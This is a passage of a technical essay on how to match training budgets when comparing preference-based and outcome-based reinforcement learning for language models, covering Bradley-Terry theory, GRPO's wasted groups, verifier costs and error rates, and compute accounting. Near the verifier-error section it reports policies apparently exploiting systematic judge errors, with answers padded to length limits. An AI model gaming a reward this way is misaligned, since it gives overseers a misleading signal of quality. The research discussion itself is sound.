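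*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of N finished training runs conveys at most log₂ N bits about the verifier, so picking the best of eight runs conveys at most three. Those three bits can still make a large difference to the score, because the good run already existed. Reinforcement learning on a pre-trained model may be similar. The 2026 reply concedes that reinforcement learning works only when the desired behaviour is a few bits away from what the model already does, and that it could not teach a language from scratch.

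In the essay, Ord already grants that bits differ in value and that a ceiling on information may not predict what a model learns. He suggests that the real problem with scarce information is that models become very skilled at the trained tasks but improve less on others. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates that reinforcement-learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times more compute at answering time. Low information per token can't explain that result by itself, because a constant shortfall would shift the curve of performance against compute without flattening it.

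### What a comparison leaves out

Learning theory asks how many labels a learner needs before it finds a good policy. To answer this for preferences, theorists need a model of how people choose, and the usual one is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives every answer y a hidden reward r(y), and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

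In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers one response to another is the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. An annotator who chooses the higher-reward response 75.5% of the time corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.13. The loss functions of DPO and of InstructGPT's reward model both come from this formula.

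The probability that an annotator prefers one solution to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of reward. In the running example, an annotator may prefer one solution to another when both are correct or when both are wrong. The label looks the same in either case, so it doesn't show whether the policy can solve the problem, as a verdict would.

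This loss matters less for training than for deciding which problems are too easy to keep or when a model is good enough to release. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which answer is best, and GRPO subtracts the group's average anyway.

### Turning preferences into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that under certain conditions learning from preferences is barely harder than learning from rewards, even though preferences can be worked out from rewards but not the reverse. Their method, the preference-to-reward interface, sits between an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a human judge.

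The interface keeps the set of reward functions that fit the comparisons so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new rollout, the interface checks whether those functions roughly agree on how much better the rollout is than a fixed baseline rollout. If they do, it returns that difference without asking a person. Otherwise, a person compares the rollout with the baseline many times. The interface converts the rollout's share of wins into a reward difference by inverting the Bradley-Terry formula, so a 75.5% share becomes 1.13. It then discards the reward functions that no longer fit.

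The algorithm then needs exactly as many rollouts as it would with true rewards, while the number of comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here d measures how complicated the possible reward functions are (roughly, how many wrong predictions a learner can make before it pins the function down), and g(ε) is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate while still getting within ε of the best policy. The number α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. The number of rollouts doesn't appear, so longer training doesn't require more human work.

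The result requires a true reward function from a known family, and a known curve with a slope of at least α everywhere. A small α can greatly increase the number of comparisons needed. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens when one answer is far better than the other, because nearly everyone picks it and the votes stop showing how much better it is. If the largest possible reward difference rises from 1 to 5, the factor 1/α² grows from about 26 to about 22,600. Wang, Liu and Jin conjecture that a better analysis could weaken this dependence.

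They also prove that learning can fail altogether without the conditions on the curve. Suppose a policy must choose between a guaranteed middling outcome and a gamble between a good and a bad one. If people always prefer good to middling and middling to bad, the rewards could be 0.5, 0 and −1, or they could be 1, 0 and −0.5. Both fit every comparison. But an even gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and +0.25 under the second, so no number of comparisons can determine the right choice.

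Some disagreement among annotators is therefore useful here, because how often they disagree shows the size of the gap, although noise only lowered the bit count. Right-or-wrong verdicts avoid the problem because, with only two levels of reward, the value of a gamble is its success rate.

The second impossibility result applies when nobody knows the shape of the curve. Suppose people prefer good to middling 70% of the time, middling to bad 80% of the time, and good to bad 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry curve fits these numbers with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and a different curve fits them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble with a 61% chance of the good outcome is slightly worse than the sure thing under the first set of rewards and slightly better under the second. (The published proof prints the two probabilities the other way round, and with those numbers the sure thing wins under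 both.)

Asking the human judge to rank K answers can reduce the number of requests by a factor of up to about K. Wang, Liu and Jin doubt this saving is real, because it requires one person to rank several copies of the same two answers as if judging each pair afresh.

Human preferences can also be cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function fits such preferences. In that case, the paper's goal is a policy, possibly a randomized one, that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. Finding this policy becomes a game between two learners. When preferences depend only on how an episode ends, two copies of a suitable reinforcement learning algorithm can play this game.

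### Learning from outcomes alone

The interface turns comparisons into rewards, and turning verdicts into comparisons is even easier. In *Human-in-the-loop*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022) take two rollouts with right-or-wrong verdicts and declare the correct one the winner, or flip a coin if the verdicts match. Any algorithm that learns from preferences can then learn from verdicts, but the conversion loses information. At a success rate of 50%, two verdicts together carry up to 2 bits. They match half the time, so the comparison carries only 0.5 bits. The verdicts can't be recovered from the comparison, because it doesn't show whether either answer was correct.

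In this setting, which theorists call *once-per-episode feedback*, the learner acts for a whole episode and receives a single label at the end. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, studied an early version in which the label is the sum of the episode's rewards. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, reduced the label to success or failure, with the probability of success following the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry. Their algorithm's total shortfall from the best policy over N episodes grows in proportion to √N, so halving the average shortfall takes four times as many episodes. Chen, Zhong and colleagues prove the same √N growth for preferences, and their lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on it in the linear case.

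Chatterji and colleagues call a success label weaker than a preference, while Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, treat preferences as a weaker form of outcome feedback. They differ mostly because an outcome is a noisy yes or no in the earlier paper and a numerical score in the later one. A scale with more levels can carry more information, up to log₂ K bits for K levels. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the once-per-episode setting to such graded scores.

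For numerical outcomes, Chen, Jia and colleagues prove that the number of episodes needed to get within ε of the best policy grows as

$$\frac{C\,d\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode, C measures how varied the situations are that different policies can reach, and d is the complexity of the functions the learner has to fit. They prove a bound of the same form for preferences. However, each comparison requires two episodes, and the bound leaves out a constant that depends on how sharply people's choices follow the reward. Annotators who are right 60% of the time and annotators who are right 90% of the time satisfy the same theorem, with very different bills.

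The paper also constructs two-step problems in which a learner needs about d²/ε² episodes if it receives a reward after each step, but a number that grows exponentially with d if it receives only the outcome. This doesn't favour either outcome rewards or preference feedback, since people comparing finished answers also judge only the whole answer.

Another of its results is more relevant to RLHF. An algorithm that fits its reward model separately, and then explores according to that model, can keep missing the data that would correct the model and so never learn the task. InstructGPT's pipeline also fitted the reward model separately, but this is a worst case, and collecting new comparisons on the current policy partly fixes the problem.

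### Why theory gives no exchange rate

These results don't establish how many comparisons are worth one reference answer when training a language model. That ratio is a constant, and the theorems describe how the number of labels grows while leaving most constants out. They are also largely worst-case guarantees, and two methods with the same guarantee can perform very differently on a given model.

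The theorems also assume that both kinds of label reflect one underlying reward. A verdict on a maths solution depends only on the final result, while a person comparing two solutions may also care about clarity, length or tone. If the final test measures correctness, some of the information in the comparisons is irrelevant to it. If the test measures how much people like the answers, the verdicts omit some of what it measures. So the number of comparisons that teach as much as one verdict depends on the test, even when the model and the labels stay the same.

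Noise is another obstacle, because the preference-to-reward interface requires a known curve connecting rewards to choices, but annotators differ and find some pairs much harder than others. The 0.2 bit from the agreement calculation uses a single average and could be several times too high.

Finally, the algorithms in these proofs are designed to collect rollouts that would resolve uncertainty, and they can request a human judgment during training. GRPO usually just samples from the current policy, and offline DPO trains on pairs collected beforehand. To learn how many comparisons teach its own model as much as one verdict, a team would have to train on several amounts of each label and find which amounts give equal results.

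## How can rollouts and verifier calls be matched?

The two arms of the running example sample almost the same number of answers, 19,200 in one and 20,000 in the other. But "equal rollouts" can refer to the answers the policy sampled, the answers a verifier scored, or the answers that contributed to an update. Under GRPO, a rollout contributes only if the rewards in its group differ, so a run can score all 19,200 of its rollouts and learn from only a third of them.

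### Groups that teach nothing

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all G rollouts in a group get the same verdict is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The table applies this formula to groups of eight and to the outcome arm's 19,200 rollouts, supposing that every problem is equally hard.

| Success rate | Groups with identical rewards | Contributing rollouts, out of 19,200 (illustrative) |
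|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 6,500 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 19,050 |
| 90% | 43% | 10,900 |

Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the waste much worse than the average success rate suggests. If the policy solved half the problems 5% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, its average success rate would be 47.5%. About 55% of groups would then have identical rewards, compared with fewer than 1% if it solved every problem 47.5% of the time.

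Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpen Without Search*, measured this gap in a real run. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on maths with GRPO and, separately, with their own method, which uses no reference answers and favours answers to which a frozen copy of the model assigns high probability. Each run sampled 9,600 answers over 300 steps, with two problems per step and 16 answers per problem. In the GRPO run, 234 of the 600 groups (39%) had identical rewards and so gave no gradient. If every problem had been equally hard, the average success rate late in training would have implied that less than 2% of groups had identical rewards.

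GRPO therefore learned from 5,856 of its 9,600 sampled answers, while the other method learned from all 9,600 of its own. The other method scored 3.75 to 5.42 points higher on three maths benchmarks, although each lead was only one to two standard errors. Its scoring also took more compute, because the frozen copy had to process every answer, while GRPO needed only a quick check against a reference answer.

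Small groups are the most likely to have identical rewards, which give GRPO no learning signal. In the running example, the arms could match on both labels and answers only if GRPO used groups of two. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) tested that group size with a 9-billion-parameter model on school maths, and 90% of groups had identical rewards, compared with the 56% implied by the average success rate. In one training run in the same paper, the figure was 69%. Matching the arms this way could therefore leave the outcome arm learning from only a small part of its rollouts.

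The share of wasted groups also tends to grow during training. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run with groups of eight in which it rose from 53.6% early on to 61.8% near the end. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) reports that the measured share matches the formula almost exactly when the formula uses each problem's current success rate, and that the share rises because the policy masters more of the problems.

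The number of sampled answers is the best of the three counts to match. Generating an answer takes the same compute whether or not it contributes, and an experimenter can fix the number of sampled answers in advance, while the number that contribute depends on how training goes. Matching contributing answers would also be misleading for a reward model. Its scores are decimals that almost never tie, so nearly every answer contributes. But GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so in a group of two, answers scored 0.70 and 0.71 get advantages of −1 and +1, just as a wrong and a right answer would, even though the difference between their scores may be only noise.

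### Choosing where to spend rollouts

Some methods sample extra groups and discard those with identical rewards, so that no group in a training step is wasted. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) estimates that filling a step with B useful groups of k rollouts takes about Bk/Φ rollouts, where Φ is the share of groups with mixed rewards. At a 5% success rate, each step of the running example would need about 190 rollouts instead of 64. The whole run would sample 57,000 rollouts instead of 19,200 for the same 300 gradient steps.

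Other methods move rollouts to the problems where they are most useful. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Pilot-Commit. With groups of 64, the policy first samples 16 pilot rollouts on each of 384 problems. The method sets aside problems with a pilot success rate below 12.5% or above 75%, and the policy samples 48 more rollouts on each of 128 of the remaining problems. The update uses all 64 rollouts for each of these. Problems that the policy solved in every pilot rollout leave the pool permanently, while problems that were too hard come back later.

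Kim and colleagues compared Pilot-Commit with plain GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. In their experiments, DAPO sampled three times as many groups as it needed and filtered out those whose rollouts all received the same reward. The table shows their results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The last column is total rollouts divided by rollouts per step.

| Method | Sampled per step | In each update | Sampled to reach 47.3% accuracy | Steps to reach it |
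|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1.56 million | 190 |
| Pilot-Commit | 12,288 | 8,192 | 1.04 million | 85 |
| DAPO | 24,576 | 8,192 | 2.70 million | 110 |

DAPO beats GRPO when both get the same number of steps, but loses when both get the same number of sampled rollouts. Pilot-Commit beats GRPO in both comparisons, but its advantage shrinks with smaller groups because the pilot uses a larger share of the budget. With groups of 16, Pilot-Commit needed about as many rollouts as GRPO on two of the four models tested, and GRPO needed at most 1.4 times as many on the other two. Pilot-Commit might save few rollouts in the running example, which uses groups of eight.

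Another experiment by Kim and colleagues supports matching on sampled rollouts. They kept the number of sampled rollouts per step at 12,288 and varied how many went into the pilot. The rollouts used for training on each problem ranged from about 40 to about 80, yet final accuracy hardly changed. They tested a single model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and every version used Pilot-Commit's filter, so the result may not hold for methods that waste more of their samples.

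Simpler rules need no pilot. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a report on training models for operations research, describes cutting a problem from 8 rollouts to 2 if every rollout was correct the last time the policy attempted it. The saved rollouts go to other problems, up to 16 each. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) gives the example of allocating 4 rollouts to a moderate problem and 12 to a hard one, instead of 8 to each.

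The benefit of moving rollouts to a hard problem depends on which problem they come from. Suppose the hard problem has a 5% success rate. Taking four rollouts from a problem the policy solves half the time leaves the expected number of useful groups almost unchanged, at 1.33 out of two, because the moderate problem's rollouts now all receive the same reward 12.5% of the time. Taking six from a problem the policy solves 99% of the time raises the expected number from 0.41 to 0.53.

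Rollout allocation, like label selection, confounds a comparison if only one arm uses it. Pilot-Commit so far works only with right-or-wrong rewards, and Kim and colleagues list reward models as an open problem. The main comparison should therefore sample uniformly in both arms, with allocation tested in an extra arm if the team wants to measure its effect. The ledger should also record how each step divides its rollouts among problems. A step of 64 rollouts can cover 8 problems with 8 each or 16 with 4 each, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that the number of problems per step and the learning rate can both change which selection method looks better.

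### What to charge the preference arm

Preference-feedback training can sample answers at two stages, first to produce pairs for people to compare and later to train the policy against a reward model. The rollout total should include both. Training again on the same pairs with DPO adds gradient steps but no rollouts.

| Arm (illustrative) | Sampled before training | Sampled during training | Total | Verifier or reward-model calls |
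|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, GRPO | 0 | 19,200 | 19,200 | 19,200 |
| Preferences, DPO on new pairs | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Preferences, DPO on stored pairs | 0 new, 20,000 inherited | 0 | 0 new | 0 |
| Preferences, reward model and GRPO | 20,000 | 19,200 | 39,200 | 19,200 |

Adding a reward model nearly doubles the preference arm's total. A second pass over the outcome arm's 2,400 problems would bring that arm to 38,400 rollouts, almost matching the preference arm without any new labels.

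Stored pairs need two totals, as hidden labels do. A team planning its next budget can count zero new answers, but any claim about how much sampling preference training requires must include the 20,000 inherited answers. Candidate answers that nobody labelled count too. In the film-review test by Han and colleagues, counting only the labelled pairs would miss more than four-fifths of the sampling.

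### What one call involves

A verifier call is an even less uniform unit than a rollout.

| Verifier | Work in one call |
|---|---|
| String match | Extract the final answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with the reference |
| Test suite | Run the submitted program on every test, up to a time limit |
| Proof checker | Translate the claim into a formal language, search for a proof and check it |
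| Judging model | Read the problem, the answer and the grading criteria, then write a verdict |
| Reward model | Read the problem and the answer in one pass and output a number |

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) timed two slow verifiers in *JURY-RL*. Their method trains a policy on maths problems without reference answers. The policy samples eight rollouts per problem, and the most common final answer goes to a verifier built around Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the verifier confirms that answer, the rollouts that reached it get the reward.

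A training step covers 128 problems and takes about 100 seconds when the reference answers are known. The proof checker adds about 200 seconds if it has not seen any of the answers before. Using a judging model with 72 billion parameters instead adds about 80 seconds. Both verifiers handle one answer per problem, so a step with 1,024 rollouts would count as 128 calls. A string match on every rollout would count as 1,024 calls, eight times as many, although it would finish almost at once.

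Each call to the proof checker can also require many model generations. One 32-billion-parameter model writes up to eight formal versions of the problem and its proposed answer, a second model checks that they mean the same as the original, and a third makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. The search stops at the first success. A wrong answer should have no proof, so it will usually use up all 16 attempts, which makes calls slowest while the policy is still weak.

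Caching every verifier result can save time only from the second pass through the training set. The set has 7,500 problems, so one pass takes about 59 steps, and no problem comes up twice within a pass. A one-pass run, like the running example, would therefore save no time. In later passes, the time per step gradually approaches the original 100 seconds as the policy repeats answers that the verifier has already checked.

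The slower proof checker was more cautious than the judging model. When it accepted an answer, it was right 84.5% of the time, compared with 75.9% for the judge, but it accepted only 88.0% of correct answers, compared with 96.1%. Policies trained with JURY-RL beat those trained with the judge by 1.0 to 2.3 points on average across nine benchmarks. However, JURY-RL also includes a fallback reward for groups in which the verifier can't confirm the answer. When Chen and colleagues gave those groups zero reward instead, policies trained with the proof checker scored slightly below those trained with the judge on two of the three models. Much of the benefit seems to come from the fallback reward, which lets the policy learn from groups that would otherwise give no gradient.

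### Can more calls make up for a worse verifier?

Verifiers make two kinds of mistake. A *false positive* rewards a wrong answer, and a *false negative* rejects a correct one. If these happen at rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, explains that J is the factor by which errors shrink the training signal. With a 10% rate for each kind of error, J is 0.8. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) argues that, as long as J is above zero, errors mostly slow learning without changing the final result. More compute should then be able to make up for a poor verifier. If J is zero or below, more training is useless or harmful.

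In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect verifier to test their effect on training. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Before each update, they randomly flipped some of the verdicts, with separate rates for correct and wrong answers, each from 0% to 50%. They repeated every combination of rates with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per problem, for a total of 108 runs per model, and measured final accuracy with the error-free verifier.

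More rollouts improved accuracy at every error rate but did not close the gap caused by verifier errors. In the formula fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 points of accuracy, so going from 8 to 32 adds about 7. The size of the gap depends heavily on the error rates. Raising both from zero to 30% lowers accuracy by less than 2 points, while raising both to 40% lowers it by about 18.

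A further test with up to 64 rollouts weakens the headline result. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% verifier errors than with 4 rollouts and a perfect verifier, and the same was true of the smaller model even at 40% errors. Extra rollouts can therefore make up for some verifier errors, but here that took 16 times as many rollouts. The experiment also doesn't test the theory directly, because the theory concerns longer learning and every run made a single pass over the data. Mitsuhashi and colleagues chose one pass because training rewards levelled off well before the end in early trials.

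They also conclude that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the evidence is weak. In the fitted formula for the larger model, the two errors do almost equal harm. In the formula for the smaller model, false positives do more harm, which is consistent with the warning in *Rate or Fate?* that false positives are especially dangerous. Each setting had only one run.

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion with real verifiers in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. Twelve different judge models supplied the training rewards by grading answers against rubrics, though not every run finished. Three expensive frontier models then graded the trained policies.

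Judging with Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. Policies trained with it scored on average only 1 point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge tested. The least expensive judge that agreed with the frontier models at least 80% of the time saved 99.7%, but its policies scored on average 2.7 points below the best judge's. On one medical test the gap was 6.2 points, and they achieved less than half of the available improvement. Most of the savings came from lower prices per token, since the cheaper judges still made 4.3 calls per answer, compared with 11.6 for the frontier models.

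These savings are relative to a hypothetical training run. Using the frontier models as training judges would have been too expensive, so the study can't show how much better the resulting policies would have been. Plesner and colleagues also picked the winning judge after seeing the results, and they did not repeat runs in a controlled way.

Some cheap judges failed badly. LFM2 24B, which agreed with the frontier models only about half the time, still improved the 8-billion-parameter policy on hard medical questions, from 0.16 to 0.21, but it made the 1.7-billion-parameter policy worse, from 0.08 to 0.03, and that policy's answers shrank to about one token. Qwen3 8B ruined the policies at all three sizes even though it agreed with the frontier models about as often as Gemma 4 26B did. Checking agreement on a fixed set of answers can thus flag a bad judge, but it can't replace a trial run.

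The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their conclusions:

- Mitsuhashi and colleagues compared damaged verifiers with a perfect one, while Plesner and colleagues compared cheap judges with the best of an imperfect set.
- A flipped verdict in arithmetic reverses the whole reward. The rubrics had 11 to 18 criteria per question on average, so one mistake usually moves the reward only a little.
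- The arithmetic study used smaller models, and the judge study suggests that weak judges hurt small models most.
- The error rates differ. Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the frontier models on about 21% of medical criteria, while the large losses in arithmetic appeared above 30%.

The results are compatible if GRPO tolerates errors of around 20% but not 40%. An earlier experiment by three of the judge study's researchers fits this, since random errors of up to 20% in coding rewards lowered scores by only about one point.

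The type of error suggests the opposite conclusion. Mitsuhashi and colleagues injected random mistakes, which a policy can't learn to exploit, but a judge may make the same mistake every time. In arithmetic experiments from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), systematic false positives, unlike random ones, caused damage ranging from a mediocre plateau to collapse. The judges in the rubric study probably had systematic errors too. Plesner and colleagues didn't directly test whether policies exploited them, but in the legal and financial runs, answers grew until between 35% and 96% of them hit the length limit. The added length could be useful detail or padding that the judges reward.

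Extra rollouts can't fix a systematic error, because a test suite with a missing case will accept the same faulty program every time. Repeated votes can't fix one either. *VSTRESS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) simulated verdicts that were wrong 35% of the time. Taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy from 66% to 77% when the errors were independent, but there was no gain when all five votes shared the same errors. When 65% of verdicts were wrong, voting lowered accuracy.

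Repeated votes on an answer also use verifier calls that could have scored other answers. With a budget of 5,120 calls, Hu and colleagues compared one vote on each of 5,120 answers with five votes on each of 1,024. Five votes per answer gave more accurate verdicts (64% against 60%) and a better policy after training (0.61 against 0.58). In other settings, single votes may be reliable enough that scoring more answers would help more.

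### A rule for matching calls

For anything slower than a string match, the quantity to match is the verifier's total running time on named hardware. The number of calls belongs in the ledger next to it, under the following rules:

- A call counts whenever the verifier actually runs. Reading a stored result doesn't count, but both arms should start with an empty cache, or the ledger should list the earlier calls that filled it.
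- Every retry counts, including calls that time out or return something unreadable. Hu and colleagues charge failed calls to the budget in the same way.
- Each vote counts as a separate call. An arm that takes five votes per rollout needs a control that spends the same verifier time on single votes for more rollouts.
- If one call contains several attempts, as with the 16 proof attempts in JURY-RL, the ledger should list the attempts too.

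Scoring doesn't need to be matched if it takes a negligible share of a run. The 19,200 string matches in the running example would take seconds, and giving the preference arm the same number of reward-model passes would not make the comparison fairer. A judging model would take long enough to need matching. Plesner and colleagues measured about 0.51 seconds of GPU time for Gemma 4 26B to grade one medical answer. At that speed, grading 19,200 rollouts would take 2.7 GPU-hours, or 13.6 with five votes on each. Offline DPO doesn't use this GPU time, so a fair comparison would give the preference arm the same number of hours for something else, such as sampling more candidate answers for its pairs.

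## How can gradient steps and total compute be matched?

Training software logs every gradient step, so the number of steps is easy to match, but two arms with the same number of steps can still receive different amounts of training. In the running example, the outcome arm takes 300 steps with 64 rollouts in each. The preference arm takes one step per batch of comparisons, so its step count depends on the batch size. One pass over its 10,000 comparisons takes 1,250 steps with 8 comparisons per batch, about 300 with 33, and about 78 with 128. Changing the batch size can therefore make the two arms' step counts agree or differ widely, even though the policy trains on the same comparisons.

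Other settings change what a step contains. A step on 64 answers processes 64,000 tokens if each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and ten times as many if each is 10,000. Extra passes over the comparisons and reusing rollouts both add steps without new data. With four updates on each batch, for example, the outcome arm would take 1,200 steps on the same 19,200 rollouts. A GRPO step usually includes generating the answers, unlike a step of offline DPO.

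Each of the usual measures leaves something out:

| Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Batch size, answer length and the cost of generating answers |
| Tokens | Model size, and whether the model wrote, scored or trained on each token |
| Floating-point operations | How much of the hardware's capacity the run used |
| GPU-hours | The type of GPU and the quality of the software |
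| Elapsed time | The number of GPUs |

### Counting operations

A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. For a model with N parameters and D tokens, researchers usually estimate

$$C_{\text{generate or score}} \approx 2ND, \qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Each token that a model reads or writes involves nearly every parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which gives 2N. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter and costs about twice as much as the forward pass. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N counts only those in use.)

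GRPO generates each rollout and then trains on it, which takes 8ND of compute, the figure used in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). A drift penalty requires a pass through the reference model, which raises the total to 10ND, as in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). Some implementations also run a separate pass to record how likely each token was under the policy that generated it, which brings the total to 12ND according to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026). The same rollouts can therefore take 50% more compute in one training setup than in another.

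The table applies these formulas to the running example, assuming 1,000 tokens per answer and not counting prompt tokens. The scoring column covers passes through the reference model and the reward model.

| Operations, in units of 10¹⁸ (illustrative) | Generating | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on verdicts, no drift penalty | 0.31 | 0 | 0.92 | 1.23 |
| DPO on stored answers | 0 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
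| DPO on newly generated answers | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 1.60 |
| Reward model, then GRPO with drift penalty | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1.88 | 3.12 |

GRPO and DPO on stored answers differ by only 4% in total compute. If the preference arm has to generate its answers, it uses 30% more compute than the outcome arm. Either cutting the preference arm to 7,680 comparisons or extending the outcome arm to 25,000 rollouts (about 390 steps) would make the totals match again. The totals are this close only because both arms use similar numbers of answers of the same length. In Olmo 3, RLVR took 34 times as many GPU-hours as DPO.

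With a reward model, the preference arm uses 2.5 times as much compute as the outcome arm. The table's figures assume a reward model that also has 8 billion parameters. Training it on the 10,000 comparisons takes 0.96 × 10¹⁸ operations, and scoring 19,200 rollouts takes another 0.31 × 10¹⁸. A reward model with 1 billion parameters would lower the preference arm's total to about 2.0 × 10¹⁸. PPO would raise it, because training a value model takes about as much compute per token as training a policy of the same size.

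If GRPO makes k updates on each rollout, the compute without a drift penalty becomes (2 + 6k)ND. Four updates take 26ND, more than three times as much as one, for the same sampled answers. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) tests a method that trains again on stored rollouts, and matches it with plain GRPO on the operations used for updates. This match favours plain GRPO because it leaves out the compute the replay method saves by generating fewer tokens. When a method uses answers that were sampled beforehand, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) adds the compute for that sampling to the method's total.

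The formulas are least reliable when the policy doesn't train on everything it generates. If the outcome arm's success rate were 5%, only about 6,500 of its 19,200 rollouts would belong to groups with a gradient. Software that skips the other groups would cut the arm's total from 1.23 × 10¹⁸ to 0.62 × 10¹⁸ operations. *Divergent Paths* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter agent while skipping such groups. Generation took 89% of the operations in that run, compared with the 25% that 8ND implies.

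The formulas also ignore software overheads and the extra compute needed to attend to a long context, which grows with every token the model writes. *sGPO* (2026) uses 12ND instead of 10ND to allow for overhead, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) cautions that such totals are normalized estimates, not hardware measurements.

Operation counts are much more informative than step counts. Limozin and colleagues compared two ways of teaching a 7-billion-parameter model mathematics from expert solutions and reinforcement learning. LUFFY, which mixes the two, trained for 500 steps and used about 6.65 × 10¹⁹ operations. Their own pipeline first trained the model to imitate the expert solutions and then ran only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, using 3.63 × 10¹⁹ operations in total. It averaged 55.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 46.3% for LUFFY in their reproduction and 50.1%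 in LUFFY's original paper. Imitation accounted for two-thirds of their pipeline's operations, so a count of reinforcement-learning steps would have missed most of its compute.

### From operations to GPU-hours

Two runs with the same number of operations can still take different amounts of GPU time. A GPU processes all the tokens of an answer at once during training, but during generation it produces them one at a time and reads the model's weights from memory for each one, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Generating many answers together reduces this idle time because the GPU can read the weights once for all of them, but the benefit shrinks when only a few long answers are left to finish.

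Suppose a GPU can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is roughly the limit of an Nvidia H100. Suppose also that training and scoring reach 40% of this limit, while generation reaches 10%. These percentages are invented for illustration.

| GPU-hours (illustrative) | Generating | Scoring and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on verdicts | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| DPO on stored answers | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
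| DPO on newly generated answers | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.78 |

GRPO now takes 68% more GPU time than DPO on stored answers, although their operations differ by only 4%. In real runs, generation also tends to take a larger share of time than of operations. When Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained with RLVR, 20 GPU servers generated rollouts and 8 updated the policy, so generation took about 70% of the GPU-hours. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates took 61% of plain GRPO's training time on small models, compared with 75% of its operations under the formula.

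GPU-hours capture these differences, but they also depend on how well the training system is engineered. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two ways of running generation and training on separate GPUs. One generates answers in large batches, while the other generates them continuously and passes each policy update to the generators immediately. Both led to similar final performance, but the continuous version got there with less compute because GPUs spent less time idle. If only one arm of a comparison used the continuous version, that arm would look better for reasons unrelated to its training signal.

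Elapsed time is even easier to misread. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports that a GRPO variant took about 84 minutes to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, while DPO took 20 minutes on one. The GRPO run therefore took about four times as long but used more than eight times as many GPU-hours.

A ledger should list operations, GPU-hours and the type of GPU. Token counts are enough to estimate operations afterwards, but not GPU-hours. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* compares its methods on operations alone because nobody had archived the timing log for one of them.

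### Why one matched budget can mislead

Even a perfect match at one budget may not predict the result at another. Khatri and colleagues model the success rate R on held-out problems as a function of training compute C:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

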